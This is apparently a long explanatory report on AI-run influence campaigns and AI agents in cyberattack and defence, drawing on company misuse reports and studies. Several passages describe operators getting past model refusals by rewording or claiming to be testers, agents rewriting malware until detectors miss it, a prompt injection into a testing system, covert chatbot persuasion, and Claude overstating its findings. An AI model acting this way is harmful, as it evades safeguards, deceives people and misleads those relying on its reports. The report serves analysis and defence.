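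Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources after its first answer, which he says usually improves the response. He gives no success rate, and the chatbot can't find a rebuttal that nobody has written yet. In such cases, Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations wants chatbots to flag limited or thinly sourced information, as many search engines do. Google and Microsoft both announced election safeguards in September, a month before their tools repeated the Talarico claim.

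A system can also decline to answer, but this works only if it declines in the right cases. In NPR's test, Bing showed AI summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries still failed to debunk the claim.

The outside controls that limit prompt injection also help when agents act on false information. After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked every incident in the report in the company's own tests, though new cases may be harder. Blocking all form submissions in software would have been simpler, and would not have required anyone to foresee that a randomly chosen page might belong to a murder investigation.

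## Covert influence campaigns run by groups of agents

An influence operation is an organised campaign to shift opinion that hides who is behind it. The deception is deliberate, unlike in the Philadelphia police case, where nobody set out to deceive. Such campaigns long predate language models, and most of the work is tedious, such as writing posts, answering replies and keeping hundreds of invented people consistent from week to week. Agents can do much of this work cheaply.

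Suppose a property company wants a town council to approve a warehouse that most residents oppose. It hires a firm that uses agents to run 20 accounts in the town's online forum. Researchers call such a group a swarm, meaning many agents that pursue one goal together while appearing to be separate people or programs.

### How a swarm could differ from a botnet

Here, a botnet is a set of fake accounts that follow a script. In the warehouse dispute, 20 such accounts would post the same slogan and like one another's posts to push them up the page. This repetition makes them easier to detect, because platforms look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would, and 20 strangers rarely write the same sentence within a minute. Paid human writers can avoid such repetition, but they are slow and expensive.

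The policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm by five features. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

In the town forum, one agent might pose as a retired teacher, chat about gardening for six months and mention local jobs only when the planning application appears. The agents can also divide the work, with one raising the subject, another answering objections and several agreeing. If the argument about jobs draws angry replies and a remark about road repairs draws likes, the whole group can switch to road repairs by the evening.

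The apparent agreement among strangers probably matters most. A resident who sees what appear to be a teacher, a lorry driver and a young parent come round to supporting the warehouse may take them for three independent opinions, much as an agent may count eleven copies of a Pravda article as eleven reports. The false agreement may be harder to recognise than the copied articles, which look alike, because the three personas would give different reasons in different words.

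### What has happened and what is forecast

Schroeder and colleagues describe their pathways to harm as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. The article moves quickly between events and predictions, so it helps to separate them.

The article's examples include the human-run Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Language models have since changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. The article also cites the Pravda network and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of these examples meets the article's definition of a swarm.

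The predictions go much further. One operator could run thousands of personas to create a false consensus that seems to span political camps. Swarms of agents could harass journalists and politicians until they leave public life, or spread enough doubt about courts and election officials to make emergency rule seem acceptable. For any of this to happen, the agents have to write convincing text, escape detection, reach people, win them over and change what they do. There is good evidence that models can do the first of these, but much weaker evidence for the rest.

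Whether AI would make influence campaigns more effective depends partly on why the 2016 campaign had so little measurable effect. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI can remove. People cost money, post slowly and seldom test what works. But if the campaign failed because few persuadable people saw it, cheaper writing will help only if it also brings a wider audience. Schroeder and colleagues do mention forces that could work against AI campaigns, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

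### Ten campaign agents among forty ordinary ones

Researchers study these campaigns in simulations because releasing a group of agents on a real electorate would be unethical. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small version of X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten have instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 play ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users lean toward the campaign's views and half lean against them.

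The simulation ran for 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share and follow. In the simplest version, each campaign agent was given only the goal. In the second, it was also told who its nine teammates were. In the third, the ten agents also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent condensed into five strategies. Orlando and colleagues ran each version three times.

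| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

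As in real campaigns, the agents boosted each other's posts, converged on one message and re-shared the same material. In their discussions, they recommended promoting content that had already done well and agreeing on key phrases. Knowing who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as holding meetings, partly because the agents imitated posts that had worked for a teammate, much as Vaid's programming agents copied cheats that had been accepted.

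No person chose the agents' individual actions, but people set the goal and may also have told the agents how to coordinate. The paper's main text describes the agents as having no coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The rise from 82% to 96% may therefore be due as much to those instructions as to the names.

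The goal-only version is cleaner evidence. Each campaign agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts, so if everyone posted equally often and agents re-shared at random, about 18% of their re-shares would have been of teammates' posts. The actual figure was 82%. Agents with the same goal apparently amplify each other just by re-sharing what they agree with.

The campaign agents were poorly disguised, though. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents' posts, and closer coordination made the campaign posts slightly more alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect the opposite, that swarms will vary their content, which would defeat detectors that look for similar accounts. An operator trying to avoid detection could mix several models and demand different styles, so the result may apply more to careless swarms than to careful ones.

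The effect on the simulated public was modest. Ordinary agents re-shared campaign posts more often when the campaign was better organised, but the audience did not become more diverse. Agents that already leaned toward the campaign took up its hashtag quickly, while opponents took much longer. Orlando and colleagues note that using the hashtag does not mean endorsing the campaign.

### IO Factory and its simulated beliefs

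*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger simulation that also measures beliefs. It placed 10,000 simulated civilians on an artificial social network. The campaign runs added 1,000 operator accounts and a manager that guided them privately but never posted. The campaign had ten phases, from reconnaissance through posting and amplification to evaluation.

One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers made 13 pairs of runs for each campaign. Both runs in a pair had the same civilians and rules, but only one had operators. Beliefs moved further toward the campaign's goal with operators than without them, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for Russia, 0.13 for insects and 0.34 for institutions.

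The team also ran the software with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. That run shows only that the software works at that scale, and all the figures for changes in belief come from the smaller runs.

When a civilian sees a relevant post, another language model rates the post, and the software then changes the civilian's belief by a fixed formula:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × the rating model's confidence

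Suppose a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.4, the update rate is 0.1 and the rating model's confidence is 0.8. If the other factors equal 1, the civilian's belief moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 points. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, the belief would have moved by 0.032 points. The campaign's total effect would also have roughly doubled, without any change in the quality of the agents' writing or the civilians' gullibility.

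The changes in belief therefore follow from a rule that the researchers wrote, and nobody has yet fitted that rule to human behaviour. Real readers may skip a post, forget it, argue with it or trust its author less afterwards. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the exposures that the software processed changed a civilian's belief, which would be very surprising in a real audience. The results are statistically significant, but that means only that the simulator produces them reliably. Olejnik and colleagues state that they "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

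The comparison was also between a campaign and no campaign, so it can't show that a swarm would do better than a conventional botnet. IO Factory is more useful for rehearsing defences, because it records every step from a post to the civilians who saw it. Researchers could, for example, change how the feed ranks posts and see how far the same campaign spreads.

### Campaigns that AI companies have caught

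Real campaigns look less advanced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both companies rate impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. The table gives ratings where available.

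| Campaign | What AI did | What people did | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign, Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | Chose topics and talking points, arranged broadcasts | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news (4) |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Drafted plans, manuals, personas and posts in several languages | Set the doctrine, repackaged material, paid for promotion | Channels on Iranian and foreign platforms (3) |
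| Fake news for supporters of the Awami League, Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts in batches | One person wrote the software and rotated 29 Claude accounts | Videos on three platforms, no sign of wider spread (3) |
| United Arab Emirates campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Wrote reports, UN testimony and profiles of politicians | Wrote the standing instructions, funded about 300 fake accounts | Several platforms, no confirmed policy effect (3) |
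| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles | Set up about 70 sites and more than 300 X accounts | Little engagement (2) |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Built software for targeting voters and running fake accounts, rewrote news | Sold the service, reworded refused requests | No sign of real uptake (2) |
| Campaign linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live chats, wrote posts, profiled people | Supplied doctrine, approved content | The group's own media and supporting accounts (2) |
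| Political posts in Kenya | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Supplied the messages and hashtags | None outside the network (1) |
| Russian state-media desks | Wrote articles, captions and voice-over scripts | Chose sources, edited, published | Established outlets' audiences (no rating) |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", United States | Wrote comments, drew comic strips | Chose the theme, posed as Americans | Little or no engagement |
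| "Tech and Tariffs", several countries | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | Chose the targets, ran fake accounts | Little or no engagement (1) |

The widest audiences came from ordinary media. The Central African campaign reached people through its radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, whose funding an investigative group traced to Russia's Wagner mercenary group. The Russian state outlets also had their own readers and viewers. AI let one employee do the work of several, but the audience already existed. Most of the campaigns that had to build an audience from scratch reached hardly anyone.

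OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August case in which accounts promoted a self-styled expert community called the International Burke Institute. According to Cyber Security News, the operators used AI-written posts on five platforms, academic articles copied under false names, and an index of national "sovereignty" that praised Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had a limited audience but had built something that could grow.

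Of these campaigns, the MEK-linked one comes closest to a swarm. Its agent platform kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. It read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to copy his style and then held political conversations with his contacts. The impersonating accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once. Even so, a committee approved content, and staff passed corrections up to managers.

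Other campaigns had one or two features of a swarm. The Bangladeshi operation ran with little supervision, but its program sent the same request each time, for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and there is no sign that audience reactions changed it. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a kind of repetition that older detectors catch. None of the eleven campaigns in the table clearly has all five features that Schroeder and colleagues list.

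The operators also used AI for analysis and planning. The Central African operator used Claude to score the station's staff against political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss. The Malaysian platform combined census data with millions of voter records to find sensitive issues in each of 222 constituencies. Anthropic compares some of this planning to the output of a staffed office, which seems a fair description of what the operators gained, although people may not read the material such campaigns produce.

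Claude's refusals had mixed results. It declined to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, a label that could have made them targets of security forces, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to defamatory material in the Malaysian case, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building. A refusal can prevent a specific harm, but persistent operators often find a version of the request that looks acceptable.

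This record has large gaps because each company sees only its own service, catches only some of the misuse there and chooses which cases to publish. It also cannot track the material once the operator takes it elsewhere. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises running open-weight models on the operators' own machines, which no AI company can monitor. A competent swarm would be unlikely to appear in these reports. Early disruption may be one reason the published campaigns had so few readers.

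OpenAI also has a commercial stake in one of the debates it describes. The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts argued that data centres raise household electricity bills, a view that many Americans hold without prompting from China. The company acknowledges that the debate is legitimate, and the involvement of foreign accounts doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Whether a conversation with AI changes minds

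Small audiences would matter less if AI could change the mind of almost everyone it reached. AI is very persuasive under favourable conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the opinion experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Others discussed a neutral topic, for comparison.

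The models moved opinions by about 13 points on average, compared with 5 for ordinary people and 7 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters managed 8, even though they included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7.

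The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Those debaters moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

An account that posts 300 words within a second doesn't look human, so a swarm of agents posing as people would have to give up much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The agents might still argue as well as a trained debater, in as many conversations at once as the operator could pay for.

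People changed their views more when their conversation partner made more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An influence operation would therefore lose little persuasive power by lying, at least until somebody else corrected it.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign that wants to influence a vote would have to hold its conversations close to the vote or keep repeating them.

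### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation about policy, which most people never ask a stranger or a chatbot for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the persuader has to wait for a chance to bring up policy.

Researchers built a working chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot began to argue covertly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally and at most once per session. The second group used the normal chatbot throughout. The third group also used the normal chatbot, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

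Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. They estimated an effect of 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

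One reason is that many people never received the treatment. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation where the chatbot mentioned basic income. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the home page.

That explains only part of the gap. If the covert treatment affected nobody who missed it, its effect on those who encountered it was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark exposes people to much less persuasion than a whole discussion. People also answered the questions right after the open conversation, before any of its effect could fade.

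A covert persuader can wait for its subject to come up naturally, which is rare, or raise it where it doesn't fit and risk discovery. In May 2025, for example, people noticed when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Velez and colleagues tested one assistant talking privately to each user, not a swarm. A fake resident on a forum can bring up the warehouse without waiting for someone else to mention it, and others can join in to make an opinion look popular, which a private chatbot can't do in the same way. But the people in the study had used the chatbot for weeks and had come to trust it somewhat more, while a forum account has to compete for attention. The study gives good reason to doubt that subtle hints have large effects, but it doesn't measure what a swarm would do.

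### The arithmetic of reach

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters reached multiplied by the average shift among those voters.

If a covert campaign reaches 2% of an electorate of 5 million, or 100,000 people, and raises support for one side among them by 1 percentage point, that side gains 1,000 votes, or 0.02 points of the total. If all 1,000 voters had backed the other side, the gap between the sides would change by 0.04 points, and very few elections are that close.

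If the campaign could instead move the same people by 21 points, it would gain 21,000 votes, or 0.42 points, enough to decide some elections. But 100,000 people would have to take part in an openly persuasive conversation. If the effect then faded to about 15% of its original size, as in the British experiments, only about 0.06 points would remain several months later. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different questions and measures.

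More persuasive methods may also reach fewer people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement takes seconds to watch and reaches people who never asked for it. A campaign can buy more of that exposure, while it can't buy voters' willingness to argue with a model for a quarter of an hour.

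Agents could reach more people indirectly, because a chatbot or news story may repeat planted claims from posts that few people read. Anyone who already owns a broadcaster can also reach a large audience easily, as the Russian cases show. The same calculation applies there, but it starts with a much larger audience.

### Small groups, perceived norms and trust

The arithmetic applies to campaigns that aim to move the average opinion of a large electorate, but many campaigns have other aims. The property company needs only a majority of the town council, which is five votes if the council has nine members, and an operator can learn a lot about nine people. The operators in the United Arab Emirates case profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, along with prominent journalists. They also wrote testimony for two speakers at a session of the UN Human Rights Council. It is unknown whether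 the material changed anyone's decision, but a poll of the public would not have detected such a change.

A swarm may also change what people think others believe, even if their own opinions stay the same. Suppose 30 real residents comment on the warehouse and 10 of them support it. If the 20 fake accounts all add supportive comments, support in the thread rises from 33% to 60%. A councillor who reads the thread may conclude that most of the town now supports the warehouse, and opponents may decide they are in a minority and stay quiet.

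The persuasion experiments don't show how often this works, because they measured people's own opinions and donations. The two simulations don't show it either. A useful test would show consenting participants a real forum with and without disguised agents and ask them to estimate what their neighbours think. It would also need to check whether they then speak up less, since a mistaken impression of public opinion may have no further effect.

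Effects on trust are even harder to measure. Schroeder and colleagues argue that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign can spread as much suspicion as the campaign itself. They make a similar point about the Russian campaign of 2016, which aimed in part to sow distrust. This is plausible, but it comes close to counting every outcome as a success, since a swarm could succeed by misleading people if it goes undetected or by making them cynical if it is exposed. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure trust before and after an exposure and compare it with trust among people who never heard the news. The article's proposed shared observatory for AI influence could supply some of the records.

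Suspicion also harms people outside the swarm. Once residents know that some accounts in the forum are fake, anyone who supports the warehouse is likely to be called a bot. A real retired teacher who wants the jobs for her grandchildren would have trouble proving that she isn't one without something like a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person.

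## Dual use: the same agent skills in defence and attack

The agents posing as residents in the warehouse dispute write much the same posts as an honest campaigner would. The harm comes from who is behind them and what they hide. Computer security has had a similar problem for much longer, because anyone who protects a system has to know how intruders break in.

Suppose the business owner opens a web shop and hires a tester to look for weaknesses. The tester lists everything that strangers can reach, finds a flaw in the login page and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the shop do something its programmers never intended. A working exploit confirms that the flaw is real; without one, the programmers could spend days on a false alarm. They then write a patch to fix the flaw, and the tester runs the exploit again to check that it fails. An intruder follows the same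 steps up to and including writing a working exploit, then uses it to copy the customers' card details.

A security tester has the owner's permission, stays within the systems that permission covers and reports the flaw to people who can fix it. An intruder does none of this but can use identical code and give an agent the same request, since anyone can type that they have permission. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies they had also broken into.

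Programs that find and exploit flaws without human help are older than language models. *LLM agents security duality* traces them to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency. People first used language models in this work mainly for advice and programming help, and agents have since begun to carry out the attacks.

### The November 2025 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People still directed the work closely in break-ins that Anthropic had found a few months earlier.

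The group's operators began each operation by naming a target. Software the group had built around Claude Code then split the work into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, which a real tester might also say.

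Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, they spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, they spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. People also decided whether the agents could use stolen passwords to move further into a network. The estimate measures only effort, and a one-minute human decision, such as choosing a ministry as the target, may matter more than four hours of scanning.

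The agents were also unreliable. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

Most of the group's tools were open-source programs that testers also use, and the group wrote its own code mainly to connect them to the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across the research systems it reviewed. Their ability to attack came from the software around the model, and the model alone often refused the same task when asked directly.

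### 832 banned accounts

One campaign can't show how attackers usually use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to help write malware, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

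Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim still received a score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

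The rise may mean that attackers have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score measures how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Changes in the techniques attackers used give some independent support for a shift towards live intrusions. Searches for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while development of malware and other tools became 12% less common.

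The number of techniques used was a poor indicator of danger. The group behind the November 2025 campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its agents linked the techniques into a complete operation and chose many of the next steps themselves.

### Malware that agents rebuild

By the time of Anthropic's September 2026 report, several unconnected groups were using agents in this way. The report's most detailed case is a Russian-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, military bodies and drone companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group.

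Security programs often recognise malware by features of its code. Once these programs can detect a tool, its makers normally have to spend time rewriting it. This group had agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed the code and retested it until none did. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the instructions behind these workflows.

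This loop weakens defences that look for known code. It is less effective against defences that monitor behaviour, because a rewritten program still performs the same actions, such as copying an entire mailbox at three in the morning. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) recommends behavioural detection for this reason.

A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan province used agents to search continuously for unknown flaws in network and security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. The agents formed a hypothesis, wrote an exploit and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, much as a manufacturer's security team would. But the group kept the exploits for its own use instead of reporting the flaws to the manufacturers.

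Criminals and activists used similar methods. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' systems, in about 34 hours. A lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 political and related targets. Another criminal obtained an AI company's access keys by injecting instructions into its automated testing system. Prompt injection therefore has at least one confirmed corporate victim, although the searches of public web pages had found little sign of skilled attackers.

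In these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More autonomy didn't always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### How much the agents added

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one example of speed, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

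But no one knows what the same attackers would have done in those months without Claude. They had open-source attack tools and other companies' models, and some had training. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the Hunan operation as the work of undergraduates. Anthropic identified two of the operators as students, but they were studying computing. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can turn a beginner into an expert.

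Anthropic's investigators could only compare what they saw with what such work used to require. To measure an agent's effect better, researchers could give people of similar skill the same practice network and randomly choose who gets an agent, just as the persuasion experiments randomly assigned conversation partners.

Agents can also increase harm without making any single attack more sophisticated. If breaking into a small web shop has a 5% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A criminal who wants money won't try it if it takes $3,000 of skilled labour. If agents cut the cost to $200, the attempt becomes profitable, and so do attempts on thousands of similar shops. Anthropic makes the same argument in general terms. The methods in its cases were familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and agents mostly made them cheaper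 to use.

### What one company can see

As with influence operations, Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Mishcon de Reya plausibly concludes that the 832 accounts probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may avoid a monitored service. The September cases have the opposite bias, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel examples and says they aren't typical.

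Neither collection can show what share of all cyberattacks involve AI, since that would also require counting the attacks that don't. A rise in bans also doesn't mean that misuse is rising at the same rate. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, possibly because of their safeguards and restricted access, or because it failed to detect any.

Anthropic also sells its models to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that attack and defence require the same abilities. The argument is still sound, within limits. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign, and one of the company's models also made the best-documented discovery of a serious flaw before anyone could exploit it.

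### The weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In 2022 NIST, the American standards institute, called for new schemes that would resist such a machine. HAWK, one of the candidates, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

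Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether it was possible to find one efficiently.

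Several Claude agents read the literature, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. One of them rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and found a way to use it. The search and the checking took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The human researcher in charge wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the work.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would require keys twice as long, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

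Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If the attack had been discovered after HAWK became a standard, companies would have had to replace HAWK in their products, and an attacker who found the weakness first could have kept it secret.

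The AI's contribution is harder to judge. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK co-designer Leo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week. If that person worked independently, the model may have brought the discovery forward by only a few days. Even so, someone without specialist knowledge supervised the last step, which specialists had missed for two years.

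Checking an attack can take longer than discovering it. In the same project, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it from start to finish.

### Flaws in software already in use

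Disclosure is much harder to manage when millions of people already use the software. In October 2026, AI found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI, frontier AI found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers had planned a coordinated release of the details, but someone leaked them first. PHP's developers issued patches on October 21. A security firm saw attempts to exploit both flaws the same day (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Six days later, Jones reported that some attacks had worked (2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical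 flaws, one of which resulted from the incomplete first repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The defenders had a head start because they found the flaws first, but they lost most of it to the leak. The incomplete repair also shows why patches are harder to automate than exploits. An exploit only has to work once, while a patch has to block the attack and its close variants without breaking anything customers use.

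Research has concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws, which is easier than fixing them. Shahriar and colleagues counted 52 papers on systems that discover flaws and 50 on systems that exploit them, compared with 19 on repair and 6 on responding to an attack in progress. In one evaluation they describe, some repair agents' patches seemed to work until testers ran the original exploit against them. In another, even the best repair agents rarely produced patches that passed both security and functionality tests. Newer models may do better, although Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in November 2026 that AI was still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

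The survey also found that 39 of 47 offensive systems (83%) could run from start to finish with little or no human involvement, compared with 5 of 35 defensive systems (14%). Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deliberate choices by developers. A defensive agent that disconnects the wrong machine can stop a hospital or a bank from working, whereas a test agent that crashes a practice server does no harm. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge, even though waiting for approval slows their response.

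### When discovery outpaces patching

In November 2026 Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Attackers can no longer use a repaired flaw against an updated computer, but they can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Google reported that month that attackers were using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix.

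The outcome then depends on how quickly people install the patch. For example, 1,000 web shops might have the same flaw, with a tenth of those still exposed installing the update each day. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 42 shops are still exposed when it is ready (1,000 × 0.9³⁰). If agents can build it in one day, 900 shops are still exposed. If half of the exposed shops updated each day instead, 500 would remain exposed after one day but only about 8 after a week.

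Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities favours organisations that can test and install updates quickly, but it favours attackers where equipment is old or nobody is responsible for updates, as in many small businesses.

Organisations also have to decide what to patch first. Between January and mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies publicly disclosed about 100,000 flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true share is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a company that treats every flaw as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that attackers never exploit.

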